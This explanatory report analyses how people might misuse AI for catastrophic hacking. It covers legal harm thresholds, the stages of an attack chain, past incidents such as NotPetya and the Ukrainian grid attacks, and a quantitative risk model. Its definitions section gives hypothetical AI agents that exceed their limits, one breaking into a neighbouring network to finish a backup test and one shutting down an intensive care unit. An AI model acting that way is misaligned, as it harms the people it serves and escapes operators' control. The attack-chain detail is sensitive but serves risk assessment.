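# How people could cause catastrophic harm by misusing AI for hacking, and the warning signs

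## What misuse, catastrophe and an attack chain are

Current AI models can write software, find flaws in it and operate other programs, and hackers can use those abilities to break into computers. Some of those computers run hospitals, power grids and water plants, so the damage can spread well beyond the machine where the break-in started. A criminal gang that now has the staff to lock up one hospital's computers might, with AI doing most of the work, lock up the computers of two hundred hospitals in one week, leaving ambulances with no working emergency room nearby.

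### Misuse, misalignment and accident

Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. An accident is harm caused by a mistake or fault rather than by misuse or misalignment.

Misuse, misalignment and accidents could all harm the same hospital. If a gang directs a model to scramble the patient records, that is misuse. If the hospital's own technicians ask an agent (an AI model that carries out many steps towards a goal by using software tools) to test the backups, and the agent breaks into a neighbouring network to finish the job, that is misalignment. If the agent misreads a date and deletes this year's records instead of last year's, that is an accident. Some cases could be mixed. For example, a gang might tell its agent to touch only the billing system, and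 the agent might also shut down the intensive care unit.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

American state law has settled on a number: more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars. It comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025. The act obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". The full test appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws, and it has two parts. A developer's model must foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

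- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

For hacking, that last phrase matters most. A criminal who approves each of the model's steps is supervising it, so the cyberattack clause does not cover the harm, however large. The clause probably does apply if the criminal gives an agent a target and leaves it to run unattended, though the statute sets no threshold for supervision. This is odd, because in the act's opening findings the legislators list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers and mention malicious uses alongside malfunctions.

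Two exclusions narrow the test further. Harm does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, or if a model acted together with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. Hackers rely heavily on published methods and other software, so anyone applying the law to a real attack would have to work out the uplift, meaning how much more the attacker achieved with AI than they would have without it.

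The act's definitions also don't explain the word "incident". If attackers break into one software supplier and through it cause $300,000 of damage to each of 4,000 customers, the total is $1.2 billion, and a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or 4,000. Ordinary, unconnected crimes are clearly separate incidents, so 2,000 attacks costing $1 million each could total $2 billion in a year without any of them coming near the threshold.

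New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different threshold from California's, 100 deaths or $1 billion, when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that version and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition, including the clause about human oversight. It adds that lost equity value is not property damage, so a fall in a victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion. An Illinois law with a virtually identical definition takes effect on the same day, according to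 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In November 2026 California's governor published recommendations that go further, including state-set safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

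The companies' own thresholds are of another kind. Developers of the most advanced models mostly test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the new legal duties, does start from harm: its definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. (Serious injuries, which count in California, are missing from that figure.) For decisions about hacking, though, OpenAI relies on three tiers of ability:

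- At tier 1 a model offers roughly what public sources offer, or gives real technical help with known methods of attack.
- At tier 2 it gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- At tier 3 it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a one-line goal.

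OpenAI's category of cyber offence also covers models that make attacks easier for "malicious actors", so a case can count even when a human is in control. The company puts crimes that a model commits on its own under a separate heading, loss of control.

OpenAI also has an older document, the Preparedness Framework, where it reserves the right to define catastrophe differently. An early version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, one of the framework's ratings, in Astra, a model then in preparation. It was also rewriting the framework that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting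 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November it had given the "Critical" rating to a released model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to vetted security customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

A rating like this does not forecast harm. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not show that the model was under it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, argues more broadly that a company that measures only abilities does not measure risk, and so cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

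*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe. It reports a survey of 272 AI risk experts in which a catastrophic outcome meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but not under the survey's.

| Threshold | People | Money | Counted over | Does an attack count if a human directs it? |
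|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident | Not under the cyberattack clause |
| The RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate | Same | Same, without lost share value | One incident | Not under the cyberattack clause |
| OpenAI's 2026 governance framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | One incident | Yes |
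| OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework | "Many" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions | No period given | Yes |
| The survey in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | 2025 to 2030 | Yes |

For hacking by people using AI, catastrophic harm is most usefully defined as harm above a stated threshold, such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident or one campaign by the same attackers. This definition uses the lower figures and omits the condition about supervision.

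### One ransomware attack, stage by stage

Hackers rarely get from a first break-in to serious damage in one step. They work through an attack chain, the sequence of stages from choosing a target to causing damage, and each stage can fail. The stages are usually described with terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, each with many techniques. An ordinary ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them, can involve all 14 tactics.

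The gang first studies possible victims and learns that this group has an outdated remote-login service (Reconnaissance). It rents servers, buys stolen passwords and leases ransomware from another criminal group in return for a share of the proceeds (Resource Development). Then it gets into a first machine, perhaps through the outdated service or because a receptionist opens a fake invoice (Initial Access).

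Once inside, the gang runs its own code on the receptionist's computer (Execution) and makes sure it can get back in after a restart or a password change (Persistence). The computer quietly contacts the gang's server and waits for instructions (Command and Control). A receptionist's account cannot do much, so the gang looks for a way to get an administrator's rights (Privilege Escalation), while hiding from the hospital's security software or switching it off (Defense Evasion). It gathers more passwords (Credential Access) and maps the network to find the patient records and the backups (Discovery). With the passwords and the map, it can move from the first computer to others on the network (Lateral Movement).

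Victims notice the last part of the attack. The gang gathers the files worth stealing (Collection) and copies them to its own servers so that it can threaten to publish them (Exfiltration). Finally, it wipes the backups and encrypts everything else (Impact). Hospital staff have to work on paper again, and ambulances are sent to other hospitals.

Real attackers skip some of these stages, repeat others and change the order. The chain is still a good way to think about risk, because the chances multiply. Suppose an attack needs ten stages and each works 80 percent of the time, given that the ones before it worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Raise every stage to 90 percent and the figure is about 35 percent, so modest help everywhere more than triples the odds. The same arithmetic limits what AI can do for an attacker. If one stage works only 5 percent of the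 time and the gang has no way round it, perfect help with the other nine leaves the attack at 5 percent. (Persistent attackers try again, of course, which is one reason the number of attempts matters as much as the odds of each.)

### What hacking tools do, and where the model comes in

Hackers have long had software for most of these stages. Scanning programs list the machines on a network and the versions of the software they run. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Other tools guess passwords or let an operator control a computer remotely. Many of these tools are legal products, and companies pay security testers to use them on the companies' own systems before criminals do.

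The flaws fall into two groups. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. A known flaw has been published and has a fix, but many users have not yet installed it. Known flaws take much less effort to exploit, because the published details help explain what is wrong and because hospitals and utilities can be slow to update machines they cannot easily switch off. AI can now help exploit both kinds. NDTV reported that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Of those, 588 were previously unknown and would have been zero-days if attackers had exploited them first. OpenAI has been sending its findings and proposed repairs to the people who maintain the software.

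By itself, a language model only produces text. Scaffolding, the code and tools around the model, turns that text into action. The hacker sets a goal and the model writes the first step. The scaffolding carries out that step with a scanner or some other tool and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. With good scaffolding, this loop can run for hours with little human input, which makes the model an agent. The hacker then has little to do beyond choosing the target and checking in occasionally.

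A statement about what a given model can do may be out of date next month if someone builds better scaffolding around the same model. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it.

### Who attacks, and what AI adds

Criminals mostly want money and would rather avoid the police attention that a death or a town-wide power cut brings. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and often want their damage to be seen. State groups spy, and some prepare for sabotage in case of war. Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse access they already have, so they can skip the early part of the chain.

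Motive tells little about skill, and for that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devised a scale of operational capacity. They drew it up in 2024 to describe who might try to steal AI models. It has five levels:

- OC1 covers amateur attempts.
- OC2 covers professionals who take whatever opportunities they find.
- OC3 covers organised crime groups and insiders.
- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
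- OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

The levels describe operations rather than the people who run them, so a state agency can run a cheap OC2 operation if that is enough for the job. Murray and colleagues assign levels to their scenarios, with ransomware at OC3 and infrastructure disruption at OC4.

They also break uplift into parts that an analyst can estimate. Their risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success to get an expected yearly cost. With invented numbers, 100 gangs making 20 attempts each, at a 5 percent success rate and $1 million in damage per success, would cost $100 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the expected cost would rise to $400 million.

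Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as AI letting attackers launch more attacks, efficacy uplift as more of the attacks succeeding, and target uplift as attackers being able to take on larger, richer or better-defended victims. In the invented example, AI provides the first two, so society loses four times as much even though no single attack is larger. Target uplift most directly pushes the losses from one incident towards a billion dollars, although one group could also reach that level by launching enough extra attacks in a single campaign.

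How far anyone can prevent misuse depends partly on where the model runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't see or stop misuse. Such models may also fall outside the new laws, since SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

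## Routes to mass harm, shown by past disasters

Hackers had caused billions of dollars of damage in a single attack before AI models could give them much help. The known cases suggest four routes from a break-in to mass harm. Hackers can run many separate extortion attacks whose damage adds up, or knock out one supplier that thousands of organisations depend on. They can sabotage an essential service, such as electricity, through its control systems (the computers that run physical equipment). They can also release malware (malicious software) that spreads from machine to machine by itself. One attack can combine several routes.

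### Many extortion attacks that add up

Hospital ransomware is the best-studied example. Attackers usually get in with a fake invoice or a stolen password, then encrypt patient records. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article for the specialists who run heart-lung machines, lists several attacks. In 2016, one shut down Hollywood Presbyterian Hospital in California for ten days, and the hospital paid a $17,000 ransom. In 2021, another disabled every clinical and non-clinical system in Ireland's national health network.

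Ransomware attacks in the United States more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, and nearly three quarters of the attacks on hospitals affected patient care. The FBI counted 249 ransomware attacks on American health organisations in 2023, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library.

It is hard to prove that a patient died because of an attack. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a 2019 attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. The suit alleges that the attending physician could not see a baby's heart monitor during delivery, and that the baby later died of the resulting brain damage. In 2020, ransomware aimed at Düsseldorf's university shut down its affiliated hospital,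 and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review from September 2026, cites a study of hospitals next door to one under attack. In those neighboring hospitals, the share of patients who survived with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The study covered one attack and few patients, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay looked at many attacks and estimated that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

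So, counting only Medicare patients, many gangs took about six years to kill roughly as many people as California's law requires for one incident. The financial damage also exceeds a billion dollars only when added up across attacks. The market researcher Cybersecurity Ventures put worldwide ransomware losses in 2016 at $1.5 billion, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017).

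If one gang attacked many hospitals in a single campaign, the harm might grow faster than the number of hospitals attacked. A hospital under attack sends its ambulances to nearby hospitals, which works only while those hospitals are still running.

### One supplier, thousands of customers

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It has a central role in 15 billion transactions a year, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs*. In February 2024, criminals working with a ransomware gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, used stolen credentials to log in to one of its remote-access portals. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the portal did not require a second proof of identity. The intruders spent nine days moving through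 the network and copying data before encrypting the systems.

Change then had to shut down key operations, which stopped the flow of money to its customers. The attackers did not have to break into any hospitals to do this. Providers had weeks of disruption and cash-flow problems, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Estimate for number affected by UnitedHealth breach grows to 190M* (2025), and the Homeland Security Digital Library cites an estimate that some lost $100 million a day.

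UnitedHealth's own costs had reached $827 million by mid-April 2024. In January 2025 the company put them at $3.1 billion, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Change Healthcare Tallies 190 Million Data Breach Victims*. That figure excludes what clinics lost while they waited to be paid. The thieves also took personal data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the American population, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

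An accident in 2024 showed how widely one supplier's mistake can spread. On July 19, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

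Hackers who took over such an update channel would have the same reach and could do more than crash the machines. This is a supply-chain attack, in which hackers break into one supplier to reach its many customers. Russian state hackers have done it in the energy sector, according to charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014, officers of the security service FSB hid malware in genuine software updates for control systems and, through these and other methods, got it onto more than 17,000 devices. The officers seem to have used it to gain access and look around, and the charges describe no damage to equipment.

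### Sabotage through control systems

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, reconstructs the attack. More than six months before the blackout, the attackers emailed office staff documents that installed malware when the recipients opened them and clicked through a prompt. They collected passwords and used them to cross from the office network into the control network, where they learned to operate three different control systems, one for each company.

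On the day of the outage, the attackers took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. At the same time, they disabled the devices that relay commands to the substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS stress that the attackers caused the outage by working the controls by hand, not with malware. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints.

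The attackers struck again in December 2016, at a single transmission substation near Kyiv. They had built malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that could send commands to the breakers without a human operator. The outage cut about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Power came back in just over an hour.

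The attackers may have wanted to do much more damage. The security firm Dragos found that they had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from surges, but errors in their code prevented it. Had they succeeded, restoring the power could have caused a surge that damaged the equipment, and the outage might have lasted months, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. Dragos cautioned that other protections in the grid might have stopped the damage even if the code had run correctly. UC Santa Cruz (2024) pointed out that neither attack came close to causing a collapse of the national grid, in which one failure sets off others across the whole system.

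The 2017 Triton attack was potentially the deadliest of the three. It targeted the safety equipment at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News reported that the hackers got in through a badly configured firewall, moved from the office network to the plant network, and installed malware on at least six controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the controllers. Once they controlled the safety system, they could have released toxic gas or caused an explosion by also attacking the plant's ordinary controls.

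Instead, a fault in the malware set off two automatic shutdowns, in June and August. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the plant's controllers, examined one in June and found nothing very unusual, so the hackers kept their access for two more months. Nobody was hurt, but the second shutdown closed the plant for more than a week. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, alleging that the malware could keep the plant running unsafely while everything looked normal.

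E&E News compares the worst that could have happened with the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. That death toll is below the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. But California's law also counts serious injuries, so an explosion of that size could well meet its threshold.

### Malware that spreads by itself

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017 through a known flaw in Windows, without anyone having to open an email. It encrypted each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. Estimates of its reach run from 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries (National Audit Office, *Investigation*, 2017) to more than 300,000 in 150 countries (Fortune, 2017). The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending, studied the damage to England's health service, the NHS.

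The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The malware had locked devices at only 34 of them. The other 46 had mostly switched off email and other systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch", a web address that made the malware stop locking new machines.

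The medical harm is harder to judge. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6 percent a day at infected hospitals, but that activity across all trusts did not change significantly. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which studied a different question, links WannaCry's impact to a higher death index at the affected hospitals for 2017 as a whole. This does not show that WannaCry caused the deaths, because hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems too.

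The WannaCry attack cost the NHS about £92 million, including £73 million to restore data and systems, according to Computer Weekly. CBS News reported that the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated potential worldwide losses at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions.

NotPetya came six weeks later and did far more damage. It began as a supply-chain attack, spreading from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm. According to Elgan (2024), it then moved through each network without any user action, by exploiting a Windows flaw with a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency and by harvesting passwords. The passwords could get it onto machines even if their owners had installed the fix for that flaw. It wiped out 49,000 computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, according to Security Magazine, and hit about 40,000 at the drug maker Merck, where recovery took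 months.

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, a White House estimate. A WIRED list on Zinio gives losses for six of the largest victims, led by Merck with $870 million and FedEx with $400 million. These six losses total about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion is an estimate for thousands of other companies, but the damage was well above $1 billion even without it.

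### Which of these were catastrophes

| Incident | Reach | Estimated cost | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ransomware, 2016 | Many separate victims | $1.5 billion | Only as a total |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 225,000 customers, for hours | Probably under $150 million | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for about an hour | Probably less than in 2015 | No |
| Triton, 2017 | One refinery, for over a week | Probably under $300 million | No |
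| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 computers | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | Disputed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Thousands of companies | $10 billion | Yes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Data on 192.7 million people | $3.1 billion | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion | Yes |

The figures for the grid attacks and Triton are rough upper limits. If every customer who lost power in Ukraine's 2015 blackout had lost $100 an hour for six hours, which is a high estimate, the blackout would have cost $135 million. Petro Rabigh sells a little over $9 billion of products a year, so a week and a half of lost sales would come to roughly $260 million.

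The "yes" entries depend on counting lost business as damage. California's law covers damaged or lost property, but much of the harm to Change Healthcare and its customers was lost income and extra expense. NotPetya fits the legal wording better because it destroyed tens of thousands of computers. Nobody has tied more than 50 deaths to any one of these events. Even NotPetya caused only a tenth of the $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues used as the threshold for a catastrophe in their survey.

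The cyberattacks that came closest to killing people did little financial damage, and the most expensive ones caused few or no recorded deaths. A threshold based only on dollar losses would therefore miss dangerous attacks on control systems.

### What made the harm larger

Shared software contributed most to the harm. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, and most could have protected themselves by installing an update. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent out critical alerts in March and April but could not force hospitals to act on them. Before the attack, it had inspected cyber security at 88 trusts, and none passed.

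Recovery often took longer than the initial disruption. NotPetya could take down some networks within minutes, but Merck took months to recover. CrowdStrike's engineers found their mistake in just over an hour, but repairs went on for days.

Being able to fall back on manual work made a big difference. Ukrainian operators could go back to running their network by hand. NHS staff used pen and paper, and WhatsApp on their own phones when email went down. Change Healthcare handled about 41 million transactions a day, too many to process on paper. E-ISAC and SANS think the Ukrainian companies also attracted the attackers because so much of their switching was automated. The same automation would slow a utility's recovery if it no longer had the staff to work the switches by hand.

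### What held the harm back, and what AI could change

The stage-by-stage analysis below is inferred from investigators' findings about these disasters. The investigators were not studying AI, and most wrote before capable models existed.

Breaking in was rarely the hard part of these attacks. The attackers used a stolen password at Change Healthcare, emailed documents in Ukraine and a poor firewall at Petro Rabigh. AI could let a gang try thousands of targets instead of dozens, though it would not make any one break-in much easier. The larger number of targets matters most when the harm comes from many extortion attacks.

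**Exploiting flaws.** WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on an exploit that a state agency had developed. Today's models can write exploits, as GPT-6 Cyber has done for Linux, so a gang may no longer have to wait for a leak. Defenders also have less time, as the average gap between the publication of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation shrank from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The average covers only flaws that somebody did exploit, and AI is not the only cause. Still, IAPS cites a survey in which just 15 percent of organisations that run control systems installed fixes at least monthly. If a worm like WannaCry appeared a day after the fix instead of two months, very few of those systems would have it installed.

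The attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid needed half a year, and probably a team, to learn the victim's network. Slowik's study of the 2016 operation, *Anatomy of an Attack* (2018), found that everything before the final grid-specific malware used fairly standard methods that even a junior security tester would recognise. AI agents are good at such well-documented, repetitive work and could probably cut those months to days or weeks. But moving that fast would create a burst of unusual activity, which is easier for defenders to notice.

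The attackers of 2016 and 2017 failed at building and testing the sabotage tool, which is also the stage where AI's help is hardest to judge. A model could well have spotted the coding errors that protected the relays near Kyiv. It could also make a tool easier to reuse. Industroyer needed a separate module for each communication standard, and North American grids mostly use a different standard from European ones, so the attackers would have had to write new code for an American target.

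An AI model cannot supply the physical equipment needed to test an attack on industrial systems. E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid first tested their malicious software on their own copies of the devices, and Triton's makers had to match the exact model and software version of one plant's controllers. Without the right hardware, attackers cannot properly test their software before using it. In tests from April 2026 cited by IAPS, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model at the time, completed a simulated attack on an office network but not one on an industrial network. Stronger models have appeared since, so that result is a poor guide to what is possible now.

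**Causing physical damage.** Grids and chemical plants have protections that do not depend on the hacked computers, such as separate relays, pressure valves and people who can close a breaker by hand. AI does not remove these protections, but it might let one group attack many places at once. Ukraine's repair crews had to deal with three companies. If thirty had gone down together, there would have been too few crews to restore them all quickly, and an outage of hours could have lasted days.

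Luck helped stop WannaCry, because its makers had left in a kill switch that one researcher could use. Kryptos Logic, the security firm where that researcher worked, estimated that the attack could otherwise have cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Computing's *There have been almost 1 billion WannaCry infections, and they're still growing*. The firm had an interest in a high estimate. If the makers had used an AI model to review their code, they would very likely have found the switch. Defenders have the same models and could use them to find such switches faster and to write fixes, but installing the fixes takes longer.

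AI helps attackers least in choosing a hub, a company that many others depend on. Change Healthcare was a single point of failure because of the way American health payments work, and anyone in the industry could have named it. A better model would make it more likely that somebody breaks into the next such company, but it would not add to the damage that follows, which depends on how many customers have no other supplier.

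AI seems most likely to loosen the limits on attackers' skill and staff, and least likely to loosen the physical ones. Attacks on ordinary office networks will therefore probably become larger and more frequent before successful sabotage of power plants and refineries rises sharply.

### Criminals who want to be paid

A common argument is that criminals will not cause a catastrophe even if they can, because they want money, a ruined victim cannot pay, and mass deaths would bring police and intelligence agencies after them. Some evidence supports this. When police told the Düsseldorf attackers that they had hit a hospital, the attackers handed over the key to unlock its files. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service also gave away its decryption tool, though it kept threatening to publish patients' data.

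In both cases, though, the restraint came after the harm. Criminals' motives affect the damage they foresee, and in several of the worst cases they foresaw little of it. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide used a leaked password to get into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The gang's ransomware hit the company's business computers. Colonial shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and panicked drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. The company paid roughly $4.4 million. DarkSide said it wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

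DarkSide soon closed under pressure from law enforcement, which is consistent with the argument. But the FBI has linked many of the developers and money launderers behind ALPHV, the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack, to DarkSide. In December 2023, after police had seized some of ALPHV's websites, its administrator encouraged the gang's partners to attack hospitals, and two months later they broke into Change.

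The Change Healthcare attack also shows that hacking for profit can cause great harm. Witty confirmed that UnitedHealth had paid a ransom of $22 million, and the attack cost the company about 140 times as much. Criminals choose victims by how much they can pay and how badly they need their systems back, which leads them to the hubs whose loss hurts the most people.

The argument fails for attackers with other aims. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the American and British governments blamed NotPetya on Russia. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The attackers seem to have aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. So even a state with skilled hackers either could not control where its malware went or did not much care.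 The United States blamed WannaCry on North Korea. Victims paid only a little over $100,000, and France's Gendarmerie nationale concluded that if money was the motive, the attack had failed.

States hold back from destructive cyberattacks mainly because they fear retaliation. Many also prefer to keep hidden access to an enemy's power grid until a war or crisis. E&E News's sources thought the Triton group was doing something similar when its malware went wrong. This restraint can end quickly if a war starts.

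The people with the least reason to hold back, such as terrorists and the most extreme hacktivists, have so far lacked the skills and staff for an attack on the scale of NotPetya or Triton. Because only the difficulty of such an attack stops them, AI that replaces skilled staff could be more dangerous in their hands than in a ransomware gang's, even though the gangs will probably use it far more often.

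## Risk models and expert estimates

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify how much AI increases the danger from hacking. They applied a general method that their group, SaferAI, described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). SaferAI meant the method to cover all the large-scale risks in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, including biological weapons and loss of control. The group started with hacking because AI was already raising the risk there and because cyber risk is comparatively easy to quantify.

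### Four factors and a chain of stages

The model takes one kind of attack at a time and multiplies the four factors described earlier to estimate the harm it does worldwide in a year:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attempt has to get through every stage of the attack chain:

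chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

Experts estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that the attacker has got through the one before, because an intruder with an administrator's password, for example, will move through a network more easily than one without it. They don't have to consider the earlier stages separately. A failure at any stage ends the attack in the model, so anyone who has reached stage 4 has already passed stages 1 to 3.

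As with the ten-stage ransomware attack earlier, modest gains at every stage multiply, and one weak stage keeps the overall chance of success low. In an invented example with five stages that each work half the time, 3.1 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises every stage to 70 percent, 16.8 percent succeed. But if one stage, such as damaging the equipment in a power station, stays at 5 percent, raising the other four from 50 to 70 percent raises the overall success rate only from 0.3 to 1.2 percent.

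If AI instead left those four stages alone and raised the weak one from 5 to 50 percent, the attacker's chance of success would rise tenfold, to 3.1 percent. A single advance can therefore make the most difference at a bottleneck. Perfecting a stage that already works 90 percent of the time would raise the attacker's chances by only a ninth, while perfecting one that works 5 percent of the time would multiply them by 20. For attacks on control systems, better phishing emails may matter less than a way to test a sabotage tool without owning the same equipment as the victim.

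### A baseline of $102 million a year

To measure what AI adds, Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI. In their most detailed scenario, gangs of about ten people lease ransomware from a larger criminal group and break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software.

The team estimated that there are about 10 such gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. It started with about 700 groups that lease ransomware and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person gangs. It assumed that 40 percent of these gangs attack firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw.

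Attempts were harder to estimate, because criminals rarely publicise their failures. The team tried three routes:

- A gang's working hours allow about 150 attempts a year.
- Records of past victims imply about 350, if one attempt in ten works.
- A gang that needs one ransom a month to keep its members happy would have to make about 400.

They settled on 200, giving most weight to working hours.

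The model treats scouting and gathering tools as certain to succeed. It leaves out stages that attackers can skip and stages whose difficulty is already counted elsewhere in the chain. The nine remaining stages have success rates between 50 and 90 percent, which multiply to an overall success rate of 6.4 percent. Each successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom (about 30 percent of victims pay, at around $550,000 each). If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, at roughly $0.8 million per success, the total is about $102 million a year.

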